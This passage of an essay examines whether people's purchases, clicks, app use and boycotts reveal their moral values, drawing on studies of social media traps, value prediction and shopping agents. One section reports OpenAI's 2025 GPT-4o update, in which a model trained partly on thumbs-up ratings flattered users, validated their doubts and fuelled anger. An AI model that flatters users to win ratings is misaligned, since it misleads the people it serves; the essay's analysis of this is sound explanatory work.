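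They also tried ranking about twenty tweets for each user by that user's own answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's ten, but mostly because users had rejected tweets from the other side and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The result could differ with a larger pool of tweets, since the algorithm had chosen about half of these based on engagement. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

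Wanting to read something is also different from approving of it. In another survey that Milli and colleagues cite, American adults said that social media platforms amplify hostile content but shouldn't. Many people could sincerely agree and still enjoy reading insults aimed at the other party. Training an AI on people's stated preferences about tweets instead of their clicks would teach it more about what they like to read, but learning what they think is right would require asking them a different question.

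### Time that people would rather not spend

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song looked for direct evidence of a conflict between impulse and intention. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults with Android phones installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. This group reduced its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. So part of the use observed in a given week comes from habits formed in earlier weeks.

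Another random group could set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override them immediately. Nobody paid them to use this feature, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using the limits into the final weeks. The group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, probably because they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

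Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use these apps 48 minutes less a day, a 31% reduction, if they had no problems with self-control. This is larger than the 22-minute reduction in the experiment because, in their economic model, overuse today creates a habit that increases use tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about how these habits fade. The researchers also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and think the feature would have had less effect without this help.

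Self-control problems affected some people much more than others, so an AI could not find out what everyone wants by subtracting 31% from their screen time. In a later account of the experiment, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that these problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Two people who each spend three hours a day on Instagram could therefore feel very differently about that time.

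The limits people set on their own app use are much better evidence. Limits are usage data too, but people set them in advance, when they aren't watching a video. A limit suggests that someone has a standard for her own conduct and thinks she will fall short of it, though the standard needn't be a moral one. In this experiment, the clearest well-being benefits of using the apps less were better concentration and less distraction, which people can want for entirely selfish reasons.

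People can overuse an app and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. But economists usually get estimates of a platform's worth by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else stays on it.

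### Using a platform and wishing that nobody did

That question can give a misleading answer if other people's use makes it unpleasant to stay away. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, therefore asked more than 1,000 American college students about both leaving alone and leaving together. They used the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak lottery, so honest answers were in the students' interest. The table shows the average answers of people who used each platform, for four weeks without it:

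| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving while everyone else stays | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving after all other participants at their university have had an offer of money to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at their university leaving, themselves included | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to leave the platform. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, where people use a product they would prefer didn't exist.

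If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, one where she and everyone else use it is worth −$24 to her. If she alone quit, she would be $55 worse off, at −$79. The trap is that using TikTok is still her better option. Her hours on it would look like enthusiasm to an AI that saw only her usage.

The student resembles the Californians who bought caged eggs and voted to ban them, because she also wants a change she can't bring about alone. But she may only want to stop missing out, whereas the Californians who cared about hens were concerned about someone else's welfare. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wanted switched off for everyone. About 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users named it as their main reason. Non-users were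 even keener to be rid of the platforms, and 83% of those without TikTok would pay for it to disappear from their campus for four weeks.

The students might also have disliked technology companies in general, or people staring at their phones. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which people can use without caring who else does. Students wanted to keep those even when the alternative was for everyone to give them up. A general dislike of technology is therefore an unlikely explanation, but some students could still have objected to social media in particular on moral grounds.

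The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Only 57% of the people who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram one agreed to take part in a study that might switch off their accounts, and those who declined may be more attached to the platforms. The researchers also said they would carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students. Participants in the Instagram study thought there was about a 45% chance of this happening. Those who thought it more likely were more negative about the platform, so the averages may understate how much people wanted it gone.

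The answers also depended on the question. While 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone on their campus to stop using it for four weeks, only 33% would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram the pattern was reversed, with 46% willing to pay and 57% preferring a world without it. Some students might like a month's break from TikTok but not want to lose it permanently. Anyone training an AI on these answers would need to decide whether it should predict the preference for a temporary break or for a world without the platform.

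### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Makers of AI assistants can also learn from their users' reactions. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

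OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score their answers. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher (invented numbers). If the main signal has a weight of 80% and the ratings 20%, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points higher overall. If the weight of the ratings rises to 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points higher. The change in weight reverses the result even though each signal's scores stay the same and nobody has decided that the model should flatter people.

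Before the release, OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users and got good results from their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the model. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' results, which it later called the wrong decision. It had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage.

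A thumbs-up is a judgement about an answer, so it is closer to a survey response than to a click, though like a click it is quick and takes little effort. A man who has quarrelled with his sister might ask ChatGPT whether he was right. He may believe that a good friend would tell him the truth, and still give a thumbs-up to an answer that supports him. His rating shows that he liked the answer, but he might rate it differently a month later if his sister had stopped speaking to him.

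The ratings may not be the only cause, since OpenAI thinks several changes that looked harmless individually may have caused the problem together. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target but harder to measure. If a company measured it by how many users came back, it would also be rewarding habits like those Allcott and colleagues found. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* describes a similar change at Netflix, which moved from viewers' ratings to engagement and then to keeping subscribers, because these suited its business better.

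### Leaving on principle

Ordinary use seldom carries a moral message, but people sometimes leave a service in protest. In early 2026 activists started a campaign called QuitGPT after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund supporting President Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that the organisers later also objected to OpenAI's work with federal agencies. The campaign grew when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and protesters gathered outside its offices in March (FOX 4, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, 2026).

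Estimates of how many people left ChatGPT vary widely. TechRadar gives the organisers' count as more than 17,000 pledges, and Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* gives a later claim of over 700,000. *Raving Against the Machine*, from the sympathetic newsletter psstpsst, puts cancellations at over four million. Nobody has independently verified the first two figures, and some of the people who signed had only promised to cancel. Pledges have the same problems as other stated preferences, and counting them doesn't show who left or who later came back.

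OpenAI's records would show more accurately how many people left, but less about why. ChatGPT's share of the American market for mobile chatbot apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, before the boycott began, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Many people were evidently already moving to other chatbots for ordinary reasons. By the same article's estimate, ten million people would be about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so even a very large protest could be hard to see in the totals.

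A subscriber can have both practical and political reasons for cancelling. Attack of the Fanboy describes a subscriber called Stephen, who was already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding and rambling answers when he heard about Brockman's donation. When he cancelled, a form asked what OpenAI could have done to keep him, and he replied, "Don't support the fascist regime." His cancellation alone would not have shown that politics played any part, and even his reply did not show that he might have stayed if ChatGPT had been better at coding.

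Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a company's 1,000 users object to it on moral grounds. During a month of protest, 15 of them leave, and 45 of the other 900 leave because they are bored or have found something better. Objectors are three times as likely to leave as other users, but they make up only 15 of the 60 who left. Staying is very weak evidence that a user has no moral objection, and would lower an observer's estimate of the chance that the user objects only from 10% to 9%.

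The strength of the evidence also depends on how hard it is to leave. Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) quotes an opinion piece in The Guardian arguing that the great boycotts succeeded because anyone could easily change brands. This may well be good advice for organisers, but the easier it is to switch, the less a switch shows about how strongly someone feels. Leaving ChatGPT is fairly easy, since a chatbot works just as well if your friends use a different one. The main obstacle is losing past conversations, which analysts advised people to download before they left.

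Leaving Instagram usually means losing touch with people, so someone who strongly disapproves of its owner may stay for years. Her continued use is therefore weaker evidence of approval than continued use of ChatGPT would be. Unless she hardly used Instagram, leaving while her friends are still there is stronger evidence of disapproval than leaving ChatGPT, because she gives up much more.

What people do when they leave a network individually can also be a poor guide to what they would do if everyone left. In January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 young American users how much money they would need to give up another app for four weeks. If they alone lost TikTok, about as many valued Snapchat less as valued it more. If everyone lost TikTok, those who valued Snapchat more outnumbered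 those who valued it less by about 15 percentage points, partly because they expected their friends to move there. An AI that learned only from people leaving TikTok one at a time would have concluded that they didn't want Snapchat instead.

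## How well purchases and usage predict a person's stated values

Researchers can test directly whether behaviour reveals values by recording what people do, asking the same people about their values, and measuring how well a computer predicts the answers from the behaviour. Two questionnaires are in common use.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgement has five foundations: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which includes chastity and self-control. It has six questions on each foundation, and a person's score for each foundation is the average of her six answers.

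The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz defines values as goals that guide people's lives across many situations, so only some of the ten are clearly moral. Universalism includes concern for the welfare of all people and for nature, but someone can value pleasure or success without using either to judge anyone's conduct.

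### A month of browsing

For *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (2017), Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues gave both questionnaires to 7,633 Americans. For a month, 5,008 of them let the researchers log the websites they visited on a computer, and the other 2,625 shared the websites and apps they used on their phones. The logs contained only the names of sites, so they showed that someone had visited Wikipedia but not which article they had read.

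The researchers split people into high and low scorers on each foundation and value. They trained a program on four-fifths of the participants, tested it on the rest, and rotated the groups until they had tested it on everyone.

Their accuracy score, known as AUROC, is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen high scorer above a randomly chosen low scorer. Random guessing would score 50%, and a perfect ranking would score 100%.

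| What the program predicted | Best score |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 58% |
| Care | 62% |
| Loyalty | 63% |
| Authority | 66% |
| Purity | 67% |
| Schwartz's ten values | 56% to 62% |
| Democrat or Republican | 70% |
| Gender | 90% |

These figures make prediction look slightly better than it is, because each is the best result from four sets of data. The score for care was 62% with computer browsing but only 55% to 57% with phone data. For benevolence (concern for the people close to you), the score from app use alone was exactly 50%.

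With a score of 62% for care, the program would put about 59% of people, not 62%, in the correct half if its ratings follow bell curves of equal width among high and low scorers. A coin toss would get 50% right.

A program this inaccurate could still be useful for comparing groups. Suppose 60% of the people in one town and 40% in another score high on care (invented numbers). A program that labels 59% of high scorers and 41% of low scorers as "high" would label about 52% of the first town and 48% of the second as "high". With 10,000 people in each town, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The program could therefore identify the town with more high scorers while mislabeling thousands of people in each, as long as its error rates were the same in both towns.

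More browsing data of the same kind probably wouldn't improve predictions for individuals much. Among the most active users, including more than about 40 of each person's most-visited sites made little difference to the scores. Page content might help more, but Kalimeri and colleagues cite a 2014 study that predicted Schwartz's values from the words people used on social media, and its best scores were also only 56% to 61%.

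### Values and the groups that hold them

Some of the program's best predictors make sense. Visits to an animal rescue site and to the petition site change.org predicted a high score on care, and use of a Bible app predicted a high score on purity. But using Snapchat predicted a low score on care and was also one of the best predictors of being under 25, so the program may have partly been inferring people's ages and assigning them the typical values of their generation. Similarly, Fox News and the Huffington Post were among the best predictors of whether people gave more weight to care and fairness or to loyalty, authority and purity, and they are also good predictors of how people vote.

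Suppose half the participants are women, and 60% of women but only 40% of men score high on care. A program that detected only gender, but did so perfectly, could predict a high score for every woman and a low score for every man. It would be right for 60% of participants, yet it could not distinguish a compassionate woman from a callous one.

A fairer test would compare people of the same age, gender and politics. If the program still ranked pairs of, say, Republican women in their forties correctly more often than chance, their browsing would contain some information about their values that their demographics did not.

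### A year of spending

Purchases cost money, so they might reveal more than browsing does. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire combined a year of bank and credit card records from 2,193 users of a British budgeting app with the users' answers to a short survey of five broad personality traits, self-control and materialism. To avoid simply measuring wealth, they used the share of each person's spending in each of 279 categories, such as supermarkets or insurance, along with patterns in where people shopped.

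The correlation between predicted and actual scores is 0 if the predictions are useless and 1 if they are perfect. Squaring it gives the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for. The average reported correlation was 0.15 for the five personality traits, or about 2% of the differences. For materialism it was 0.33, or about 11%.

Materialism is the closest of these traits to a value, since one of the three questions used to measure it asked whether people admire those who own expensive homes, cars and clothes. More materialistic people spent a larger share of their money on jewellery and a smaller share on donations. But Gladstone and colleagues suggest that buying jewellery might be a sign of materialism in women and of agreeableness in men, who are more likely to buy it as a present.

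Across all seven traits, predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 when based on spending, 0.11 when based on age and gender, and 0.20 when based on everything together. Spending therefore adds information beyond age and gender. But some of its predictive power probably reflects age and gender, because adding them barely improved the predictions. For agreeableness, which includes sympathy and warmth, age and gender alone predicted better than a year of spending.

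The average correlation rose from 0.15 with one month of data to 0.19 with six months, but a full year did not improve it further.

### Predicting what people would pay for eggs

Researchers can also test how well values predict choices. For *Consumer Beliefs, Knowledge, and Willingness-to-Pay for Sustainability-Related Poultry Production Practices*, Lusk (2018) had 2,037 Americans who eat eggs make 12 hypothetical choices between cartons. He used these choices to estimate how much extra each person would pay for a cage-free label. He also asked which "food values", such as price, taste or animal welfare, mattered most and least to them.

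| What Lusk used to predict willingness to pay | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|
| Food values | 16% |
| Beliefs about egg labels | 11% |
| Beliefs about egg production | 7% |
| Demographics | 7% |

Even these shares are a little too high, because each includes the effect of information about hen housing that Lusk showed some respondents. They also overlap, so we can't add them up.

On average, though, values made a big difference to what people would pay. Lusk estimates that someone who ranked animal welfare as most important would pay $2.20 more for a dozen cage-free eggs than someone who ranked it as least important. A shop could use that figure to plan what to stock in a town where many people care about animal welfare. But people with the same food values still differed greatly in what they would pay, so values are a poor guide to any one person's choice.

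Predicting people's values from what they would pay is no easier. If all the food values together explain 16% of the differences in willingness to pay, then willingness to pay can explain at most 16% of the differences in how highly people rank animal welfare, at least with a straight-line prediction. An AI given the exact amount each of Lusk's respondents would pay for cage-free eggs could still infer little about how much each said animal welfare mattered.

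This is partly because people want cage-free eggs for other reasons. Believing the eggs were healthier strongly affected what people would pay. Believing the hens were better off had the smallest effect of the five label beliefs Lusk tested, and it was not statistically significant. Some of the unexplained differences must also be error, since 12 choices on a screen give only a rough estimate of what someone would pay.

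### Models that imitate shoppers

Researchers now train language models to imitate individual shoppers. A model may predict what someone will buy without having learned what she cares about.

*OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 692 Amazon shopping sessions by 51 people, who also described their personalities and shopping habits. In response to occasional pop-ups, the shoppers gave 604 explanations of why they had just done something. The researchers showed four language models part of a session and asked for the shopper's next action. The best model got it exactly right about 22% of the time, and adding the shopper's profile didn't consistently help.

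Those models had no special training for the task. In *Customer-R1*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the same recordings and raised its accuracy from 7% to 40%. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) analyzed 31,865 sessions from 3,526 users and also found that training on click records worked much better than prompting alone.

Customer-R1 reports that its model reached 40% accuracy with the shoppers' correct profiles and 38% with no profiles, so the correct profiles added only about 2 points. Accuracy fell to 29% when the profiles were swapped among shoppers, but most of that drop came from the wrong profiles misleading the model, so it doesn't show that the model had learned a lot about individuals.

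The model also wrote a reason before each action. Its training rewarded it for predicting the right action in the right format, but not for giving the right reason. Shoppers had explained only 207 of the 5,856 actions, so another language model made up the missing explanations after seeing what the shopper did. Accuracy fell to 34% without any reasons, which shows that they helped prediction but not that they were the shoppers' own.

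The simulator in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026) reproduced a real customer's purchase of a cheap household item and explained it by describing the item as a useful, low-risk addition to the kitchen. That explanation is plausible, but the customer might have been buying a present. Similarly, a model could predict every carton of cage-free eggs a shopper buys without showing whether she buys them for the hens' welfare or for her own health.

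Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ShopMind*, try to recover the reasons as well. They point out that a discount may look like a bargain to one shopper and a sign of poor quality to another, and that shops' records rarely contain such thoughts. They therefore built a system that simulates shoppers along with their beliefs, doubts and intentions, and trained a second model on 5,000 simulated sessions to infer the thoughts from the actions. They report that this model's output improves measurements of real shoppers' "consumption values" and predictions of their clicks. But the thoughts in its training data came from the simulator, so the model is unlikely to recognise a shopper who worries about hens if the simulator never generated one.

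Imitation models have particular trouble with people who don't buy. In the OPeRA test, shoppers ended their session without buying 40 times, and two of the four models never predicted it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and found that the simulations were close to reality for people who eventually bought something, but far too engaged for those who didn't. The paper's explanation is that developers train language models to be helpful and responsive, so the models have seen very few examples of people losing interest. This is a serious weakness for inferring moral values, because people who object to a product often leave without buying it.

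### Whether the behaviour or the questionnaire is at fault

The tests on browsing and spending use questionnaire answers as the correct measure of a person's values. If the predictions are poor, behaviour may contain little information about values, or the questionnaires may measure values badly.

Random error in the answers is the easier problem to deal with. Researchers estimate a questionnaire's reliability, from 0 to 1, by checking how well a person's answers to similar questions agree. They can then correct for the error:

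corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

The materialism questions had a reliability of 0.62, so correcting for random error in the answers raises the correlation from 0.33 to 0.42 (0.33/√0.62). Even then, spending accounts for only about 18% of the differences in materialism between people. The care questions that Kalimeri and colleagues used were more reliable, at 0.76, so random error is unlikely to be the main reason for the low score in predicting care.

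The correction doesn't help with answers that are consistently wrong. If a man exaggerates his compassion on all six care questions, his answers agree with each other and make the questionnaire look more reliable. As with surveys about ethical shopping, people may be describing who they would like to be.

One of Gladstone and colleagues' comparisons is hard to interpret. In earlier studies, Facebook Likes predicted the five personality traits considerably better than spending did. The researchers suggest that people use Facebook to show others who they are, while spending leaves only accidental traces of personality. But people can also present themselves well on a questionnaire, so Likes may predict the answers better because they reveal more about people, or because people give the same flattering picture of themselves in both places.

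Replacing the questionnaire with someone else's judgement, such as the psychologists' labels in the Taobao study, doesn't solve the problem, because outsiders can misread a shopper too. Asking a language model to answer for the shopper would be worse. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) lists earlier findings that such answers vary less than people's, depend on how the researcher words the prompt, and lean towards the opinions of some groups.

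A better study would add a donation as a third measure, alongside questionnaires and ordinary purchases. For example, researchers could collect a year of receipts from 2,000 shoppers and ask them about farm animals twice, a month apart. If people's answers changed a lot in that month, researchers should not expect receipts to predict them well. Later, each shopper would receive $20, read the same description of a charity that improves conditions for hens, and decide in private how much to give it. A donation costs the shopper money, which a survey answer does not, and it isn't influenced by taste, colour or health benefits, as a choice of eggs can be.

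The researchers could then check which of the two earlier measures predicted the gifts:

| Questionnaire predicts the gifts | Receipts predict the gifts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Receipts contain little information about concern for hens |
| No | Yes | The questionnaire is the weaker measure |
| Yes | Yes | Both contain some information, perhaps about different parts of the value |
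| No | No | Both are poor measures, or the gift is |

The last row is possible because someone who hates cages may distrust charities or need the $20 for rent. The study would therefore need other measures too, such as a secret vote on how to spend a shared fund or the opinion of a friend who knows the shopper well. The researchers should also repeat the comparison among people of similar age, income and politics. Otherwise, receipts might predict the gifts only because richer people buy more expensive eggs and give more to charity.

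## How an AI should use evidence from behaviour

Suppose researchers ran that study and it let an AI calculate exactly how much weight our egg shopper gives to hens when she shops. According to premise 3, the AI should learn and act on this weight, but no amount of data about the shopper can establish that premise.

### Why choices may lack authority

Gabriel argues that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do, because people can be mistaken. If everyone in a town bought eggs from caged hens, an AI could learn to predict their orders perfectly without learning whether it is right to cage hens. Gabriel makes the same point about people's beliefs, so training the AI on surveys instead of purchases wouldn't solve the problem.

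Data on behaviour can help an AI apply a principle it already has. For example, an AI with the principle "spend a customer's money the way she would" needs to know how she spends it. But the principle has to come from somewhere other than the data.

Gabriel also describes three ways an AI could do harm by giving people what their choices suggest they prefer. One is that people choose things that are bad for them, because they don't know the effects, are addicted, care too much about the near future or even want to hurt themselves. For example, an assistant that learned from a year of a problem drinker's orders would keep supplying gin.

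People also have preferences about how others live, including their sexuality and private behaviour, and some of these are malicious. If an AI automatically counts these preferences, it may help restrict other people's freedom. For example, a father who buys software to read his adult daughter's messages shows a strong preference about her life, but an AI shouldn't give it much weight.

Finally, people adapt to what they have. Gabriel quotes Sen's observation that someone who has had few opportunities may become reconciled to deprivation. A woman who grew up poor might never consider more expensive products, even once she can afford them. An AI could correct for her income and still conclude that she is content with the cheapest products. If it then kept its best offers for people used to better ones, it would add to the original unfairness.

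### Those who bear the cost

None of this quite fits our egg shopper, because caged eggs hurt the hens, who don't buy anything, rather than her. An AI that learns how much hens matter from egg sales will give their suffering only as much weight as shoppers will pay to prevent it. If all shoppers stopped caring, the AI would give that suffering no weight, even though the hens would be suffering as much as before.

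Workers do buy things, but usually not the things they make. In an invented example, 1,000 people each buy a shirt and would each pay 10 cents more for one from a safer factory. That comes to $100, but the safety measures cost $500, so an AI that considered only the buyers would reject them. If the factory has ten workers and each would pay $60 to be safer, their $600 brings the total to $700, which is enough to justify the measures. But if the workers earn so little that they could pay only $20 each, the total falls to $300 and the AI would reject the measures again, though the danger is the same. Counting the workers' willingness to pay therefore isn't enough to protect them.

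Gabriel raises the same problem for animals and for people who aren't born yet. An AI that followed the preferences of people alive today would still give future people some weight, because many of us care about our grandchildren. He expects us to care less about people further in the future, and would rather protect future people on the principle that they matter too.

A defender of purchase data could reply that an egg receipt is meant only as evidence of the buyer's values, and that an AI can learn about hens and factory workers from other sources. This is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up premise 3 for any decision that affects others. The weight the buyer gives to hens is then only one thing the AI should consider.

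### The case for deference

There is a good case for an assistant buying what the shopper usually buys when the groceries are for her. The money is hers, and she knows about her other expenses, such as a school trip or an overdue gas bill. Weighing the hens' welfare against those expenses is up to her, even if she does it badly. An assistant that switched her to cage-free eggs at an extra $2 a week would spend an extra $104 of her money in a year, and she might not notice for months.

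There is also reason to distrust anyone who would overrule her in the name of better values. A few companies develop most of these assistants, and their customers didn't elect them. A developer who feels entitled to buy one customer more expensive eggs for the sake of hens could also replace another customer's halal meat for the sake of cattle. A shop that takes a percentage of each sale also earns more from expensive eggs, so its assistant would place the same order whether the company cared about hens or profits.

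The attitude-behaviour gap can become an excuse for steering people. *LLMGreenRec* (2026) describes a recommender system that works out what a shopper is looking for and recommends environmentally friendly products. Part of the reasoning is that well-meaning shoppers find such products hard to identify, get tired of deciding and go back to familiar ones. The system would help those shoppers. But others say they want green products and then decide not to pay the higher price, and some were never interested. For them, the system would only promote what its designers prefer. Even so, showing someone a greener product interferes much less with her choice than buying it for her.

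Gabriel, who wants AI to follow moral principles, shares some of this worry. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to discover the true morality and build it into machines. He mentions, for example, John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they like unless they harm someone else. This would protect the shopper's choice of toothpaste, but whether it protects her choice of eggs depends on whether the principle covers harm to hens.

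An assistant can defer to a shopper about what to buy without deferring to her about everything. It could order caged eggs for her and still answer honestly if she asked how the hens live.

### Six ways to fill the same order

To compare the main proposals, suppose an assistant has to order eggs for the shopper who says farmers shouldn't keep hens in cages but buys eggs from caged hens.

| Proposal | What the assistant does | Main cost |
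|---|---|---|
| Follow her purchases | Orders caged eggs | Repeats her mistakes and old habits |
| Follow her statements | Orders cage-free eggs | May spend her money on something she only says |
| Treat both as noisy signals | Estimates the chance that she cares about hens | Someone has to supply the likelihood ratios |
| Use the choices she would make if informed | Orders what she would buy if she knew how the hens live | Someone has to decide which choices count |
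| Ask for her values and reasons | Asks why she buys the caged eggs | Takes up her time, and she may flatter herself |
| Apply norms for a shopping assistant | Orders the usual eggs and mentions the others | People have to agree on the norms |

Following her purchases is probably the best policy for toothpaste, where little can go wrong. Following her statement about farmers is harder, because it wasn't about her own shopping. She may want a law against cages but not want to pay more in the meantime, like many of the Californians who voted for the ban.

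Treating both as noisy signals means combining their likelihood ratios. Suppose 90% of people who care about hens say that they object to cages, and so do 60% of people who don't care (invented numbers). Her statement then has a ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Buying the cheap eggs had a ratio of 0.79 among the 200 shoppers in the first section. If the odds that she cares are even to begin with, they become:

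1 × 1.5 × 0.79 = 1.185

That gives a 54% chance that she cares. The statement alone would have given 60% and the purchase alone 44%, so the two nearly cancel out. The result depends heavily on how many indifferent people claim to care. If only 30% do, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the chance based on both pieces of evidence rises to 70%.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that, among people who care, those who say so are no more likely to buy cage-free eggs than those who keep quiet, and that the same is true among people who don't care. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have extended the Boltzmann model to ordinary sentences, so an AI could use one model for both statements and purchases, though it would still need to know how reliable each is.

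The 54% figure also isn't enough to decide what to order. Three-quarters of the invented shoppers who cared about hens still bought the cheap eggs, so even an assistant that was certain she cared couldn't assume she wanted to pay more. Because the figure is so close to 50%, it is mainly a reason to ask her.

In behavioural welfare economics, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed an influential way to find the choices a person would make if informed. They record the conditions of each choice along with the options. Roughly, they count option A as better than option B only if the person never picks B when both are available. Before applying this test, they can exclude choices made under conditions that distort judgement, such as addiction.

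Suppose our shopper buys caged eggs when she is in a hurry and cage-free eggs on the rare days when she reads the labels. If all her choices count, neither kind is better for her, but the cage-free eggs are better if the hurried choices are left out. She might object that labels make her sentimental and that she budgets more sensibly in a hurry, and her choices can't show whether she is right. Gabriel adds that a fully informed person can still have cruel or self-destructive aims, so someone who knows that the hens suffer and doesn't mind would go on getting caged eggs.

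Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman would ask people about their values directly, using a language model as the interviewer. They treat a value as something a person attends to when choosing. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, an assistant learns that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. Our shopper might explain something her receipts don't show, such as that she would pay one dollar extra but not two, or that she is saving up for a month and will switch after that.

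But the interviews take time, and people may give an assistant the same flattering answers they give pollsters. *Paying to Know* (2026) warns that an agent that asks twenty questions before every purchase would be worse than the shop it replaces. It suggests separating a person's lasting traits, including ethical constraints, from what they want on a particular occasion. The assistant could then ask about hens once and remember the answer.

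Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow norms that suit their role and that the people they affect have agreed on. An assistant that buys a woman's groceries might have to stay within her budget, order her usual products unless she says otherwise, and not hide alternatives she would want to know about. An AI that advises a legislature on hen housing would have other duties, such as considering the hens, the farm workers and families who can barely afford eggs. The woman's receipts could determine her grocery order but have almost no influence on the advice to the legislature.

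This addresses the main fault in premise 3, which gives a value the same weight in every setting. But agreement would be hard to reach, because egg farmers and animal welfare groups would want different norms, and someone would have to represent the hens' interests. Even a norm that everyone accepts, such as "mention relevant alternatives", wouldn't settle whether to mention the cage-free eggs once or every week.

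The proposals can also be combined. Norms for the assistant's role could determine which evidence it uses and when it should ask. For a weekly carton of eggs, it seems sensible to start with the usual order and ask one question about the exception.

### What alignment research means by values

Much of the research on aligning AI with human values offers developers little help in choosing between these proposals. Smart and colleagues found that most of the 94 papers they read left values undefined and used preferences as a stand-in. Of these papers, 90% treated values as measurable, 91% didn't specify whose values the AI should follow, and only 9% based values on principles.

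Some of these results are more reliable than others. The two people who annotated each paper agreed about 86% of the time on whether it based values on preferences or principles, and about 75% on whether it defined values at all. But they agreed only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% treated them as fixed is not very reliable.

The sample also favours research on preferences. Smart and colleagues chose from papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cited four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. Researchers who cite those works are especially likely to use preferences themselves, so preferences may be a less common stand-in for values in the field as a whole. Citing those works seems less likely to stop researchers from defining values.

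### Agents that shop for people

Some assistants already place orders. Amazon says that customers can tell Alexa for Shopping to add their "frequently ordered cleaning products" to the cart, or to buy a T-shirt when it costs $15 or less. These customers have asked for their usual products or named a price, but an instruction like "keep me stocked" would leave much more for the assistant to decide.

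Researchers usually test such agents on how well they work out what someone wants. In the *APeB* benchmark (2026), for example, an agent gets a vague request and a user's history, and has to choose between similar products. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, instead asked how far the agent may go once it has found a suitable product. They cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

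The researchers built scenarios from real histories of clothing purchases and hotel reviews. For example, a shopper might have complained about the fit of several past purchases. Each scenario started with everything in favour of buying, and the researchers changed one thing at a time, such as making the sale final or removing the information about fit. Fifteen people imagined they were the shopper and decided whether the agent should buy automatically, ask first or not buy. Their most common answer was to ask first.

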